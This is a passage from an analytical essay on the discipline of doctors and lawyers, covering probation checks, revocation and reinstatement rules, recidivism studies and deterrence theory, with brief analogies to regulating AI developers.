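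Critics also complain that violations go unpunished, and Gordon's case supports them. When he broke his probation, the board extended it by three years, although its guidelines recommended at least five years for what he had done. The physician health programs were lenient too. Only 42% of them reported a doctor's relapse to a licensing board, hospital or other outside body as part of their first response.

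McLellan and colleagues defend that leniency. Only 33 of the 126 doctors who tested positive once did so again, and coworkers might stop referring addicted doctors if they expected a single relapse to end a career. This argument is persuasive for a doctor who drinks off duty and accepts more treatment, but much less so for one who keeps doing what led to the probation. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* recommends that boards consider revocation when lesser wrongdoing continues after attempts to correct it.

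The threat of revocation is credible because California's board does revoke some licenses for breaches of probation. But it works best when the breach is a plain fact, such as a positive test or a missing monitor, and the doctor has to stop work before anyone argues about the standard of care.

### What a regulator can check

Conditions differ a great deal in how far the board has to trust the doctor.

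| Condition | How the board can check it | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Drug and alcohol tests | Results come directly from the laboratory | Use between tests |
| Courses | Certificate from the course provider | Whether the doctor's habits have changed |
| Prescribing limits | State database of controlled-drug prescriptions | Prescriptions that a colleague signs |
| Telling hospitals and insurers | Ask them | Workplaces the doctor has not disclosed |
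| Chaperone | Ask the chaperone and patients | Visits that nobody mentions |
| Practice monitor | Random notes and site visits | Care that the notes describe wrongly |
| Drug log | Compare it with stock and patient records | Entries missing from both |
| Quarterly declaration | Compare it with other evidence | Anything that left no other evidence |

Outsiders can check the first four fairly well. The declaration rests almost entirely on the doctor's word, backed by the risk of a perjury charge. The monitor's reports are less independent than they look, because a monitor who reads patient notes is mostly reading what the doctor chose to write. Leung caught the telephone examination only because it was physically impossible, and he would probably have missed a plausible false entry.

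If an AI developer were on probation, a regulator could test its released model directly, much as a laboratory tests a urine sample. But to find out whether the company had followed its safety procedures during training, the regulator would have to rely largely on records written by the company's own staff, unless inspectors had been there at the time.

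## Revocation and the way back

A regulator can revoke a license when conditions on it fail or the misconduct is too serious for them. It often chooses between revocation and a long suspension based on whether it thinks the person could ever return, and it can later change its mind.

Kenneth Lawson was a criminal defense lawyer in Cincinnati with an addiction to painkillers. He stole settlement money from half a dozen clients and failed to represent 15 properly, according to the ABA Journal's *Disbarred lawyers who seek reinstatement have a rough road to redemption*. In July 2008 the Ohio Supreme Court suspended him indefinitely, noting his efforts to deal with the addiction. The court then learned the full extent of his drug crimes from a second complaint. His doctor had written 700 to 800 prescriptions, many in other people's names. In September 2011, after Lawson had served his prison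 sentence, the court disbarred him because an indefinite suspension "would fall short of protecting the public".

Some courts tie revocation to particular conduct instead. From 1979, New Jersey disbarred every lawyer who knowingly took client money, whatever the reason and even if the lawyer paid it back. Court News Ohio reports that Ohio customarily disbars lawyers who keep practicing while suspended and do not cooperate with investigators. Even someone who believes in second chances could accept the Ohio practice, because a suspension can't protect clients from a lawyer who ignores it.

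### How permanent it is

Ohio's medical board can choose between ordinary and permanent revocation, so Carol Hayes could apply again. Disbarment is always permanent for Ohio lawyers. Jonathan Coughlan, then the state's disciplinary counsel, told ABA Journal that a state should not call a sanction disbarment if it lets people return. Instead of disbarring a lawyer, Ohio can impose an indefinite suspension, as it first did with Lawson. The lawyer can ask the court to lift the suspension under the Ohio Supreme Court's *Ohio Gov. Bar. R. 25*.

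Most US states let disbarred lawyers apply to return. The American Bar Association recommends a wait of at least five years in its model rules. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Administrative Determinations by the Supreme Court* (2024) counted 41 states and the District of Columbia that allowed applications, most of them after five years, and eight states where disbarment was permanent. New York requires a wait of seven years. Washington State accepts a petition after five years but readmits nobody before six, according to Washington Courts. In the UK, the Medical Act 1983 lets a doctor erased from the medical register apply for restoration after five years, and no more than once in any 12 months.

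Louisiana allows both permanent disbarment and disbarment with a chance of readmission. Its courts can disbar a lawyer permanently only if the conduct was egregious and they see "no reasonable expectation of significant rehabilitation", according to ABA Journal's *Should disbarred lawyers be given second chances?* The court therefore has to predict the lawyer's future character at the time of disbarment, when it has less evidence than it would have later.

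New Jersey was one of the eight states where disbarment was permanent until October 2024. It changed its rule after the case of Dionne Wade, who ran a small practice for clients with little money. A random audit in 2017 found that she had sometimes borrowed from client accounts to pay her bills. She had always repaid the money, she had no earlier discipline, and a client whose money she had borrowed testified for her. The court still disbarred her in 2022 because its rule allowed no exceptions, but it also asked a committee whether disbarment should always be permanent. The committee voted 21 to 5, with two abstentions, to let disbarred lawyers seek readmission. The court can still disbar a lawyer permanently in egregious cases, and a second disbarment is always permanent.

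People who favor permanent bans say that clients must be able to trust lawyers with their money, that a fixed rule is clear, and that it saves courts from hearing petitions. Hamilton (2019), in *Treating All Attorneys Fairly*, concedes the last point but doubts that the public knows the rules well enough for them to affect its confidence in lawyers. He also describes Matthews, a lawyer who had misappropriated client funds. New Jersey permanently disbarred Matthews, while the District of Columbia, on the same facts, let him apply for reinstatement after five years.

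The case for allowing applications seems stronger when a court can refuse them. A right to apply poses little risk to the public if the court is strict, while a permanent ban would keep out someone like Wade no matter how much she changed. Allowing applications may also reduce litigation over disbarment. Law360's *Less NJ Attys Litigated Disbarments In 2025 After Rule Change* reports that fewer New Jersey lawyers fought disbarment in 2025, possibly because they could now hope to return.

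### A petition, step by step

Wade should be able to apply from about the middle of 2027. The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Readmission After Disbarment* (2024) sets out the procedure, which begins well before she files anything.

The committee considered making disbarred lawyers wait three, five or seven years before they could return, and settled on five. Some members thought three years without work was serious enough. Another, who had worked on disciplinary cases, said disbarred lawyers often need longer than that to deal with addiction or other problems and show they have changed. Five years is the minimum, and the court says it does not expect everyone to be fit to return by then.

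**Re-examination.** In the 12 months before she files, Wade must pass the state bar examination and a separate test on professional ethics. She must also take courses the court chooses, probably including some on managing client accounts. The committee wanted to let the court decide whether to require the bar examination, as most states do, but the court made it compulsory because every applicant will have been out of practice for at least five years.

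**Restitution.** Wade must comply with every earlier order to pay money, including disciplinary costs. A lawyer whose clients received money from the state's compensation fund must also repay the fund. If the lawyer proves hardship, the court can let her finish repaying it within a year of readmission, or two at most. Wade's clients lost nothing, so this step would probably be easier for her than for most applicants.

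**Notice.** The disbarred lawyer must notify everyone whose complaint led to her disbarment or was dropped because of it, and they can object. Under such a rule, Thomas Girardi would have had to notify the clients whose complaints California's State Bar closed because of his disbarment.

To petition for reinstatement, Wade must pay $1,500 and list every job, lawsuit, debt and source of income she has had since her disbarment. For each job, she must name her supervisor and explain why she left. She must also attach her tax returns for each of those years and give up the confidentiality of other records the authorities want to see.

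The Office of Attorney Ethics, which investigates and prosecutes lawyers, has 90 days to object. A new board then makes a recommendation to the New Jersey Supreme Court, usually based on the documents alone. The court appointed the board's first members with effect from April 2026. Wade has the burden of proof, and the standard is clear and convincing evidence, which is well above "more likely than not" but below "beyond reasonable doubt".

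If the court readmits a disbarred lawyer, it can require a second signature on her client accounts, regular audits, or supervision by another lawyer. It can also order treatment and testing if she has an addiction. If the court refuses to readmit her, she must normally wait two years before applying again.

A refusal is more useful if it comes with reasons. In the 1990s a New York court twice rejected a petition from a disbarred lawyer named Citrin without explanation. It also refused to show Citrin's new lawyers the committee report it had presumably relied on, according to New York Legal Ethics' *“Citrin” Case*. Decisions like these seem to give an applicant nothing to use in preparing a better application.

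### Remorse and character witnesses

New Jersey requires a petitioner to demonstrate rehabilitation through "acts evidencing personal reform and current good character". The Alaska Supreme Court's decision in *In re Wiederholt* shows that such a test can be demanding.

The court had disbarred Jon Wiederholt in 1994 for forging a client's signature on a check and for stating falsely that nobody had paid a judgment his client had won. He worked in construction for about a year and then did legal research for six lawyers in Anchorage. In 1999 he became the first disbarred lawyer in Alaska to ask for his license back. His witnesses included a former supreme court justice, and even the bar association's only witness favored his return.

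The court refused to reinstate Wiederholt. It adopted a presumption against reinstatement and a list of ten factors that other courts commonly use, including the seriousness of the original misconduct, the time since then, competence, restitution and remorse. Wiederholt was competent, but he still maintained that he had not deserved disbarment and that he and the court defined unethical conduct differently. The court decided that his lack of remorse and his record, which included assaulting an opposing lawyer, outweighed his witnesses' testimony.

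In other cases the offense alone is enough to prevent reinstatement. Dennis Hughes, a Tennessee lawyer convicted of bribing a witness, applied to return in 2004, supported by 15 witnesses and more than 60 letters. The state's supreme court refused because his return would damage the bar's standing. Its chief justice objected that this amounted to a permanent ban for some lawyers, which the state's rules did not then provide for.

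### How many return

In 2011, lawyers filed 674 petitions for reinstatement or readmission, and 67 lawyers returned after disbarment, according to an ABA survey of state disciplinary systems reported in ABA Journal. The success rate for disbarred lawyers can't be calculated from these figures, because the 674 petitions include some from suspended lawyers. The survey had no results from Connecticut, Hawaii or Oklahoma, and only partial results from New York.

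A better comparison is with the number of disbarments. The same survey counted 1,046 lawyers disbarred in 2011, 394 of them by consent. For every 100 lawyers disbarred, about six returned to the profession. This ratio is only a rough guide to an individual's chances, because the two groups were different people and the number of disbarments had risen sharply since 2010.

Newer figures are incomplete. Lawyers in Pennsylvania filed nine reinstatement petitions in 2025, of which five succeeded and one failed, according to the Pennsylvania Disciplinary Board's *Disciplinary Board Issues 2025 Annual Report*. People with weak cases may never apply, which would raise the success rate. Warren Lupel, a Chicago lawyer who handles reinstatement cases, told ABA Journal in 2013 that he charged $20,000 to $25,000 and advised people who had been to prison for work-related fraud not to apply.

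Many others fail the bar examination. Across the 11 jurisdictions in The Bar Examiner's *2025 Statistics* (2026), 83 disbarred or suspended lawyers took an examination in 2025 as a condition of reinstatement, and 18 (22%) passed. Seven of 35 passed in California and two of 17 in New Jersey. Florida does not report these lawyers separately. Lawyers already admitted elsewhere who took a special, often shorter, examination for attorneys passed 68% of the time.

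California began requiring the examination in 2010. Petitions fell from 22 in 2009 to about nine a year afterwards. The requirement protects clients from lawyers whose knowledge is out of date, but it would not have detected the problem with Wade, who knew the law and borrowed the money anyway.

### Can a tribunal tell who has reformed?

Courts generally treat moral character as a stable trait. They expect someone who has it to be honest with clients, judges and creditors alike, and they require someone who once lacked it to show that they have acquired it. Critics argue that courts have barely changed this approach in a century, even though psychology and behavioral economics have changed how researchers think about trustworthiness. In their view, honesty depends a good deal on the situation, so a lawyer who would never steal from a friend may still borrow from a client account when the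 rent is due and nobody is checking.

If the critics are right, much of the evidence at a reinstatement hearing is weak. New York disbarred John Panara in 1998 for taking client funds, among other things, and readmitted him in 2019. The court cited his honest management of businesses and his charity work, according to ABA Journal's *Disbarred attorneys trying to get their licenses back face an uphill battle*. Twenty years of honest business is impressive, but it does not show how he would handle a client's settlement money. His witnesses had also seen him during a period when he had good reason to behave well.

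Remorse is even less reliable, because courts reward it and petitioners know that. Leslie Levin, a law professor at the University of Connecticut, told ABA Journal that an apology does not prove rehabilitation, and that it is very difficult to predict who will offend again. Wiederholt might have done better if he had been less candid about his opinions. The emphasis on remorse is also unfair to anyone a court disbarred by mistake. Georgia refused to readmit one lawyer partly because she still denied the original charges, and an innocent lawyer in her position would have had to lie to satisfy the court.

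Courts can answer some of this criticism well. Besides their impressions of the petitioner, they consider tax returns, debts, employment, treatment and repayment over several years, and five years of sobriety is much harder to fake than an apology. A judge cannot use research on how people behave in general to determine which of two petitioners will steal, and the critics have not supplied a test that can. When the evidence is unclear, the burden of proof keeps the petitioner out, so the petitioner rather than the public bears the consequences of the court's uncertainty.

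This is a persuasive defense of caution, but it doesn't show that courts readmit the right lawyers. Courts have little chance to find out, because they can count how many readmitted lawyers offend again but never learn how many of those they refused would have been safe to readmit.

The better response is to rely less on the prediction. Andrew Kent, a professor at Fordham Law, wants lawyers who return after misappropriating money to tell their clients what they did and to undergo periodic audits. If dishonesty depends on circumstances, a regulator can change them. Requiring a second signature on Wade's client account would have made it much harder for her to borrow from it, whatever her character. Regulators of AI developers would need such checks even more, since a company can replace the executives who apologized.

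### Resigning or moving away

Some doctors and lawyers who expect to lose a disciplinary case surrender their licenses before it is decided. Samuel Bellicini, who had problems with alcohol and gambling, resigned from the California bar in 1993 and regained his license in 2008.

Ohio makes resigning during a disciplinary case less attractive by barring the lawyer from returning, just as if the court had disbarred them. In one such case, the Ohio Supreme Court (2012) withdrew all the lawyer's rights to practice and recorded the departure as a "resignation with disciplinary action pending". Anyone who looks the lawyer up will see this warning, but it does not establish what the lawyer did. A regulator can fix this by accepting a resignation only with an admission, or at least a conditional one like Eric Gordon's.

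Someone who loses a license in one state could also keep working in another state where they are licensed. To prevent this, states use reciprocal discipline, in which one jurisdiction imposes a sanction because another has already done so, usually without trying the facts again. The American Bar Association's *Model Rules for Lawyer Disciplinary Enforcement* call for disciplinary authorities to notify every other jurisdiction where a disciplined lawyer has a license.

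Robert Hoskins was licensed to practice law in Kentucky and Ohio. Kentucky suspended him for 60 days in February 2015. Ohio did the same in April and made his return conditional on, among other things, reinstatement in Kentucky. He never met the conditions, and in May 2017 Ohio disbarred him over other misconduct. The Kentucky Supreme Court then disbarred him permanently because Ohio had (*Kentucky Bar Association v. Robert Hansford Hoskins*).

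Copying another state's sanction is harder when the same word means different things in the two states. Rhode Island lets disbarred lawyers apply to return after five years. When it disbarred a lawyer who also had an Ohio license, the Ohio Supreme Court decided that an indefinite suspension was the closest match. The suspension would last at least until Rhode Island reinstated the lawyer. Similarly, lawyers whom New Jersey disbarred because another state had done so must normally regain their license in that state before New Jersey will reinstate them.

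These rules can let the strictest state decide for the others. Lawson moved to Hawaii, where he taught law students and worked on wrongful convictions, and said he would apply to join the bar. Hawaii lets its own disbarred lawyers apply for reinstatement after five years, but it requires newcomers to be in good standing wherever they have had a license, which Lawson can never be in Ohio. In 2019 Hamilton found that he was still not in the Hawaii bar's directory. John Gleason, who has run lawyer discipline in Colorado and Oregon, objects to permanent disbarment partly because it blocks people in this way. His objection is reasonable in Lawson's case, but a state that ignored other states' findings would attract the lawyers they had removed. It would be fairer for each state to accept the facts another state has established but decide for itself how long the ban should last.

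None of this works if the second regulator doesn't know about the first sanction, as happened with some of the doctors who were restricted abroad but free to practice in the UK.

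## How often sanctioned professionals offend again

When a court or board lets someone return, it predicts that they will not offend again, and recidivism rates should show how often it is right. Published rates for doctors range from about 3% to about 35%. Doctors' behavior is unlikely to have differed that much between studies, so most of the spread probably comes from what the researchers counted and for how long. In the largest study of lawyers, half of the disciplined lawyers who were not disbarred offended again.

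### Doctors

Grant and Alfred's *Sanctions and Recidivism* (2007) examined discipline by US state medical boards. According to PBI Education's *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult*, the study found that 9.7% of doctors offended again after a mild sanction and more than 20% did after a medium or severe one. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* gives the second figure differently, stating that about 20% of doctors who received severe sanctions were repeat offenders.

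The two versions sound alike but measure different things. One measures how many doctors offend again after a sanction, and the other measures how many severely sanctioned doctors already had a record. If a board punished second offenses more harshly, the latter figure would rise even if no doctor behaved any worse.

Canadian provincial regulators disciplined 606 doctors between 2000 and 2009, according to HCPLive's *Canadian Study Finds Small Number of Docs Responsible for Most Disciplinary Actions*. Of these, 51 (8.4%) committed 64 repeat offenses. Including their first offenses, those 51 doctors seem to have committed about 19% of all offenses. Medical Xpress (2011) reported that only 6% of the disciplined doctors lost their licenses and that the median suspension was four months, so nearly all of the 606 had a chance to offend again.

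The Washington Medical Commission, the state's medical board, reviewed its records for 2008 to 2020 in *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* (2022). Of the 975 doctors and physician assistants it had disciplined, 66 (6.8%) were disciplined again for any reason. Almost half of this further discipline (48%) was for failing to comply with an earlier order, and without those cases the rate would be about 3.5%. The commission's totals are slightly inconsistent. It reports 1,011 disciplinary events, but 975 people, 66 of whom were disciplined at least twice, should account for at least 1,041.

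PBI followed 210 California clinicians, most of them doctors and pharmacists, for 6 to 11 years after they passed its courses in ethics, professionalism or professional boundaries. Six of them (2.9%) repeated the misconduct that had sent them to the course, and 14 (6.7%) did something else wrong. Another 28 (13.3%) came back to their regulator's attention for other reasons, such as surrendering a license, retiring or failing a competence assessment. The rate is therefore 3%, 10% or 23%, depending on which of these cases are counted. PBI prefers the lower figures, but it has an interest in them because it sells the courses. Its own staff classified the cases, and it left out everyone who failed a course.

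The highest rate for doctors is about 35% sanctioned again within five years, calculated by combining Arnhart and colleagues' results for doctors with and without remedial courses. Two studies of nurses that PBI cites found rates of 26.6% and 39% over a similar period. The 39% may not describe nurses in general because it comes from a case-control study, in which researchers usually choose how many repeat offenders to include.

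*Preventing Ethical Disasters in the Practice of Medicine, United States, 2008-2016* (DuBois, 2022) covers 280 cases of doctors who improperly prescribed controlled drugs, sexually abused patients or performed unnecessary invasive procedures. In 97% of the cases, the wrongdoing was repeated and intentional. People sometimes quote this far higher figure, but it is not a recidivism rate, because much of the repetition may have come before any sanction. *Exploring unnecessary invasive procedures in the United States* describes 79 cases, and in more than half of them the doctor performed such procedures over a period of five years or more. These studies are better evidence of how late regulators catch the worst doctors than of how those doctors behave after a sanction.

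### Lawyers

Figures on lawyers are scarce. The largest study is by Kyle Rozema, a law professor who combined public discipline records with employment data on 672,000 lawyers in 36 states and the District of Columbia. ABA Journal's *Using data, law prof finds many disciplined lawyers represent consumers* reports that 4.4% of the lawyers, about 30,000 people, had a disciplinary record. Half of those who were not disbarred reoffended.

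That rate is startling, but it may not mean that lawyers behave worse than doctors. Rozema counted sanctions as light as a public censure, and if the records covered whole careers, some of the lawyers had decades in which to offend again.

The State Bar of California should have the best single-state data. In 2019, its trustees began reviewing how often lawyers return to the discipline system after a warning letter, a reproval or probation, according to the State Bar's *Regulation and Discipline*. But the State Bar put its recidivism rates in a separate statistical report, and the headline figures in its *2019 Annual Discipline Report* (2020) do not include them. Researchers know even less about lawyers who go through diversion, which lets lawyers accused of minor misconduct avoid discipline by confidentially meeting certain conditions.

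### Why the rates cannot be compared

| Study | People followed | What counted as a repeat | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Why Quantifying Recidivism After Remediation Is So Difficult* | 210 California clinicians, 6 to 11 years | The same misconduct | 2.9% |
| *An Evaluation of Clinicians with Subsequent Disciplinary Actions* | 975 Washington clinicians, up to 12 years | Any further discipline | 6.8% |
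| Canadian study reported by HCPLive | 606 doctors, up to 10 years | A repeat offense that led to discipline | 8.4% |
| Grant and Alfred | US doctors | A further board sanction | 9.7% after mild sanctions, over 20% after heavier ones |
| Arnhart and colleagues | 4,061 US doctors, 5 years | A further board sanction | About 35% |
| Rozema | Disciplined US lawyers who were not disbarred | A further disciplinary offense | About 50% |

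**A new sanction does not always mean a new offense.** Most of these studies count sanctions because boards keep records of them. One of PBI's examples of a minor later problem is a clinician who missed a drug test because the laboratory had closed early. A single offense can also lead to several sanctions if other states copy the first one. The Washington commission found that many of its repeat cases arose this way, in what it calls the "reciprocity" loop. A national database will contain more of these copied sanctions than one state's records, unless researchers remove them.

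The error can run the other way too. A doctor who overprescribes to 40 patients may receive one sanction for all of it.

Studies follow sanctioned professionals for different lengths of time, which can affect whether a case counts as a success. At least 17 patients accused Philip Leonard, a neurologist in Texas, of sexual misconduct. A jury acquitted him in one criminal case, and another ended in a plea agreement. In December 2004 the state's board restricted his license for ten years and barred him from contact with female patients. He resumed treating women in 2014. A male patient complained to the board about him in 2015, and he lost his license in 2018. A study that followed him for five years from the 2004 order would have recorded a success because it would have ended before the 2015 complaint.

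The Washington figures also show why five years is too short. Of the 66 repeat offenders, 27 drew complaints between six and ten years after their first discipline, and just over half of those complaints led to more discipline. The commission took an average of 565 days to move from a complaint to a later sanction, so a doctor first disciplined near the end of the study would rarely appear as a repeat offender, even after offending again immediately.

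**Some offenses go undetected.** Washington's repeat offenders had drawn an average of 3.2 complaints before the commission first disciplined them. Some of those complaints were surely unfounded, but probably not all of the early ones. In 2010, a nurse told Michigan's medical board that the oncologist Farid Fata was giving patients drugs they did not need. The board found no wrongdoing, and Fata continued until his office manager filed a lawsuit in 2013. A court later sentenced Fata to 45 years in prison.

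Such cases occur in more than one state. Wolfe, in *State Medical Boards Fail to Discipline Doctors With Hospital Actions Against Them*, found 5,887 doctors in the Data Bank with hospital discipline but no board action. Courthouse News reported from a state audit that one California lawyer drew 165 complaints between 2014 and 2021 without any discipline, so a study of repeat sanctions would not include this lawyer.

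The number of recorded offenders can rise sharply just because a regulator checks more closely. In 2018 the State Bar of California had criminal conviction cases against 210 lawyers. The next year almost every active lawyer in the state had to give new fingerprints, which the State Bar used to obtain records from the state's Department of Justice. The number of lawyers with such cases rose about elevenfold, to 2,346.

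Regulators also look harder at people they have already sanctioned. California's State Bar gives top priority to cases in which a previously suspended lawyer's new alleged misconduct has caused significant harm. In 2019 it resolved 136 top-priority cases for every 100 that arrived, compared with 97 for the rest. Courts are also less forgiving the second time. According to Illinois Courts, the state's supreme court expects a lawyer with a disciplinary record to have a "heightened awareness" of the rules. A lawyer with a record is therefore more likely than one without to be sanctioned, or to be sanctioned more heavily, for the same mistake.

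**Recidivism rates depend on whether researchers count people who have left practice.** These people cannot commit another professional offense unless they practice illegally. In 2019, California disbarred 117 of the 303 lawyers it disciplined. Counting them would make the State Bar's recidivism rate look much lower than Rozema's, which leaves out disbarred lawyers.

### A worked example

Suppose a board sanctions 100 doctors and they all stay in practice. Over the next five years 20 of them offend again, once each, so the true rate is 20%. If the board detects half of the offenses, it will report a rate of 10%.

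That calculation assumes each doctor offends only once. A board with an even chance of catching each offense can still catch most offenders if they offend repeatedly. If each of the 20 doctors offended twice, for example, the board would catch about 15 of them at least once and report a rate of 15%.

The example with one offense each changes if 30 of the 100 doctors leave practice immediately after the sanction, some because they lost their licenses and others because they surrendered them or retired. The observed rate then depends on which doctors left and on whether the researcher divides by the original 100 or by the 70 still working.

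| Who left | Doctors who offend again | Offenses detected | Rate among all 100 | Rate among the 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 doctors at random | 14 | 7 | 7% | 10% |
| 16 of the 20 who would have offended, and 14 others | 4 | 2 | 2% | 3% |
| 30 who would not have offended | 20 | 10 | 10% | 14% |

The observed rate ranges from 2% to 14%, although no doctor became any more or less inclined to offend.

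In the second row, the board has made patients much safer by removing most of the dangerous doctors. The low rate comes from incapacitation and is no evidence that the sanction changed how anyone behaves. In the third row, the same number of doctors left, but patients are no safer.

Better monitoring would raise the reported rate. If all 100 doctors stayed in practice on probation and monitors caught nine in ten offenses, the board would report 18% instead of 10%. Anyone comparing the two figures might wrongly conclude that probation had made doctors more likely to reoffend.

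### Prediction is not effect

The claim that a past sanction predicts future trouble is easy to confuse with the claim that a sanction changes conduct.

The evidence for the first is strong. US boards discipline about 0.5% of doctors a year, or at most about 2.5% over five years. Among the previously sanctioned doctors in Arnhart and colleagues' study, the rate was about 35%, some 14 times as high. Part of the gap must come from closer scrutiny, and part from breaches of board orders, which doctors without a record cannot commit. But even if half of the repeat sanctions were for such breaches, as in Washington, the rate would still be about seven times as high.

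None of this shows whether the sanctions worked, because we don't know how often the same doctors would have offended again if their boards had done nothing. The recidivism rate was 35%. If it would have been 60% without sanctions, the sanctions did a great deal of good. If it would have been 35%, they had no effect, and if it would have been 20%, they did harm.

Bad conduct can predict later discipline even when no sanction comes in between. *Unprofessional Behavior in Medical School Is Associated with Subsequent Disciplinary Action* compared University of California, San Francisco medical graduates whom a board later disciplined with other graduates from around the same years and in the same specialties. The disciplined doctors were more likely to have behaved unprofessionally as students, when they had no medical licenses and no board could have sanctioned them.

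Much of the research was designed to predict who will offend again. Jeyalingam, Matelski and colleagues, in *The Characteristics of Physicians Who are Re-Disciplined by Medical Boards*, studied what kind of doctor is disciplined more than once. The Washington commission did a similar analysis and found that 53% of its repeat offenders worked alone, compared with 7% of all practitioners in the state. A board could use that finding to decide whom to monitor, but it does not show what effect the first sanction had.

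The commission suspects that doctors who work alone lose touch with professional norms, and discipline may push some professionals into working alone. *Professional Discipline and the Labor Market* (Rozema, 2024) found that disciplined lawyers were more likely than similar lawyers to end up in firms with limited oversight and to serve unsophisticated clients. ABA Journal reports that many moved into solo practice, often in criminal or family law. A lawyer with no colleagues and with clients who may not recognize bad work has more opportunity to offend and is less likely to face a complaint, so discipline could increase offending while making it harder to detect. Rozema describes the evidence on why these moves happen as only suggestive, and some of the lawyers might have gone solo anyway.

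Grant and Alfred recommended revoking the licenses of doctors who keep incurring penalties and offering rehabilitation to those who can improve, as California Healthline reported. Revocation works by stopping doctors from practicing, so the case for it requires only that past offenders are likely to offend again. The case for rehabilitation requires evidence that it changes what doctors do, which recidivism rates do not provide.

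### After a reprimand and after a suspension

Grant and Alfred's results come closest to separating light sanctions from heavy ones. Doctors were more than twice as likely to offend again after a medium or severe sanction as after a mild one. Boards may give heavier sanctions to worse doctors, which is a much simpler explanation than heavier sanctions causing doctors to reoffend. The true gap may be even wider, because some of the severely sanctioned doctors could not practice for part of the time.

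The other studies mostly combine the groups. In the Washington review, 71.5% of disciplinary actions were reprimands, 21% were stayed suspensions and 7.5% were revocations, but the commission does not give a separate repeat rate for each. Most of the Canadian doctors could work again within months, so their 8.4% repeat rate covers few people who returned after a long absence.

There appears to be no published reoffending rate for professionals who return after revocation. *What Can State Medical Boards Do to Effectively Address Serious Ethical Violations?* reports that between 20% and 39% of doctors investigated for severe wrongdoing later resumed practice, depending on the type of violation, and that some of them moved to a new state first. These figures don't show whether the doctors offended again. For lawyers, the numbers are very small. If 10% of the 67 who returned after disbarment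 in 2011 offended again, that would be about seven people.

California's State Bar gives top priority to new misconduct by lawyers reinstated after disbarment. This is sensible when nobody knows how risky such lawyers are. It will also make their recidivism rate look worse if it is ever published, because the Bar is more likely to investigate their offenses quickly.

### What a test of the effect would need

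To find out whether a sanction changes conduct, researchers need to compare people who did the same thing and received different sanctions. Boards could not reasonably revoke licenses at random, but Grant and Alfred found that boards varied widely in how severely they punished similar violations. A study could follow two groups of doctors who had overprescribed to a similar degree, one in a state that usually suspends doctors for it and the other in a state that usually reprimands them.

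A comparison of strict and lenient boards would have to group doctors by offense rather than by sanction. A strict board also disciplines doctors whom a lenient one would ignore, so the doctors it sanctions will have committed less serious offenses on average and may reoffend less for that reason alone. A more reliable comparison would use cases within one state that are assigned by chance to stricter or more lenient judges.

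Both groups would also need the same chance of being caught. Complaints are a poor measure because a public sanction may prompt more of them. Random checks by people who do not know who was sanctioned would be much better. New Jersey's random audits of lawyers' client accounts, one of which caught Dionne Wade, come close to this.

Researchers would then have to track everyone across state lines, record who stopped practicing and when, and count offenses per year of practice. Many boards could not supply this data now. *Addressing Recidivism* (2022), an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Regulation*, reports that North Carolina's medical board analyzed its own records on opioid prescribing in 2019 and found them too inconsistent and incomplete to support meaningful decisions about recidivism. PBI had to drop 87 clinicians from its study because no public document explained why they had taken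 the course. PBI recommends that boards give each type of offense a standard code, which would be inexpensive and would help almost every study of this kind.

The study would also have to be large. Suppose a heavier sanction cut the observed rate from 10% to 7%. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 1,350 doctors in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Washington disciplined only 975 people in 12 years, so several states would have to pool their records. A regulator of frontier AI developers could not run such a study, because it would have only a handful of companies to compare. It would instead have to inspect each sanctioned company closely enough to see whether its conduct had changed.

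## Whether the threat of losing a license deters others

If revoking one doctor's license makes many others more careful, a regulator can prevent a lot of harm by sanctioning very few people. Otherwise, it has to find and stop offenders one at a time.

### When an offense pays

The economist Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), treated offending as a choice in which people weigh costs against benefits. In its simplest form, the theory predicts that a sanction will deter an offense if

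*probability of the sanction × loss from the sanction > gain from the offense*

Suppose Hayes's license is worth $3 million to her, roughly the income she would lose over the rest of her career without it. Prescribing opioids to anyone who asks would bring in an extra $200,000. If doing so gives her a 5% chance of losing her license, her expected loss is $150,000, so she still comes out ahead. At 10%, her expected loss rises to $300,000, more than she would gain. The break-even point is just under 7%.

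This assumes that Hayes cares only about averages. If she dislikes risk, a smaller chance would be enough to stop her. She also acts on the chance as she perceives it, so a board that became stricter would not deter more doctors until they noticed.

The real chance of revocation is probably below 5%. Medical Xpress (2024) reported on a study of more than 100 cases of opioid-prescribing misconduct, in which only six doctors lost their licenses. Even if boards caught half of the doctors who overprescribe, which seems optimistic, the chance of revocation would be about 3%. Hayes's expected loss would then be $90,000, although the risk of lesser sanctions, legal fees and a damaged reputation would add to it.

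A legislature can make up for a low chance of a fine by increasing the fine, but it can't increase the penalty of revocation in the same way, because Hayes can lose her license only once. If the gain rose to $600,000, the board would have to raise the chance of revocation above 20% to deter her. The threat is even weaker for a doctor close to retirement. Someone with only $300,000 left to earn would take the $200,000 unless the chance of revocation exceeded two-thirds. A doctor who has already done enough to lose her license also risks little by offending again, apart from a greater chance of getting caught.

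Criminal penalties can raise this ceiling, but *The Opioid Doctors* describes dozens of doctors who had their licenses revoked for improper opioid prescribing and never faced drug-dealing charges. Rewards could also raise it, because a doctor who earned them would have more to lose. According to California Healthline, Grant and Alfred recommended combining sanctions with rewards for good care.

### Certainty and severity

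In Becker's formula, doubling the probability of a sanction has the same effect as doubling the loss. Research on crime suggests that the probability matters more. Daniel Nagin's *Deterrence* reviews this research and relies mainly on five studies of the threat of prison.

Two studies tested whether young people offend less once they reach the age at which adult courts, with their harsher sentences, take over. Neither found convincing evidence that they do. A program in Richmond, Virginia, that threatened felons with longer sentences for gun crimes had no apparent effect. California's "three strikes" law, under which a third serious offense could mean 25 years or more in prison, reduced arrests by about 20% among people who already had two strikes, but the long sentences probably cost far more than the crimes they prevented would have. The threat of punishment worked most clearly in a randomized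 trial on unpaid fines, in which many people paid when they faced imminent jail, even for a short time.

Nagin concludes that a penalty has to be unpleasant, but that making an already long sentence longer adds little. The evidence that more policing deters crime is much stronger. In one randomized experiment, police roughly doubled their patrols in high-crime spots, and calls about crime fell by 6 to 13%. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2025) similarly ranks the certainty of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. Nagin is less sure about speed, which few researchers have measured. If speed matters, California's disciplinary cases are a poor deterrent because they take three years.

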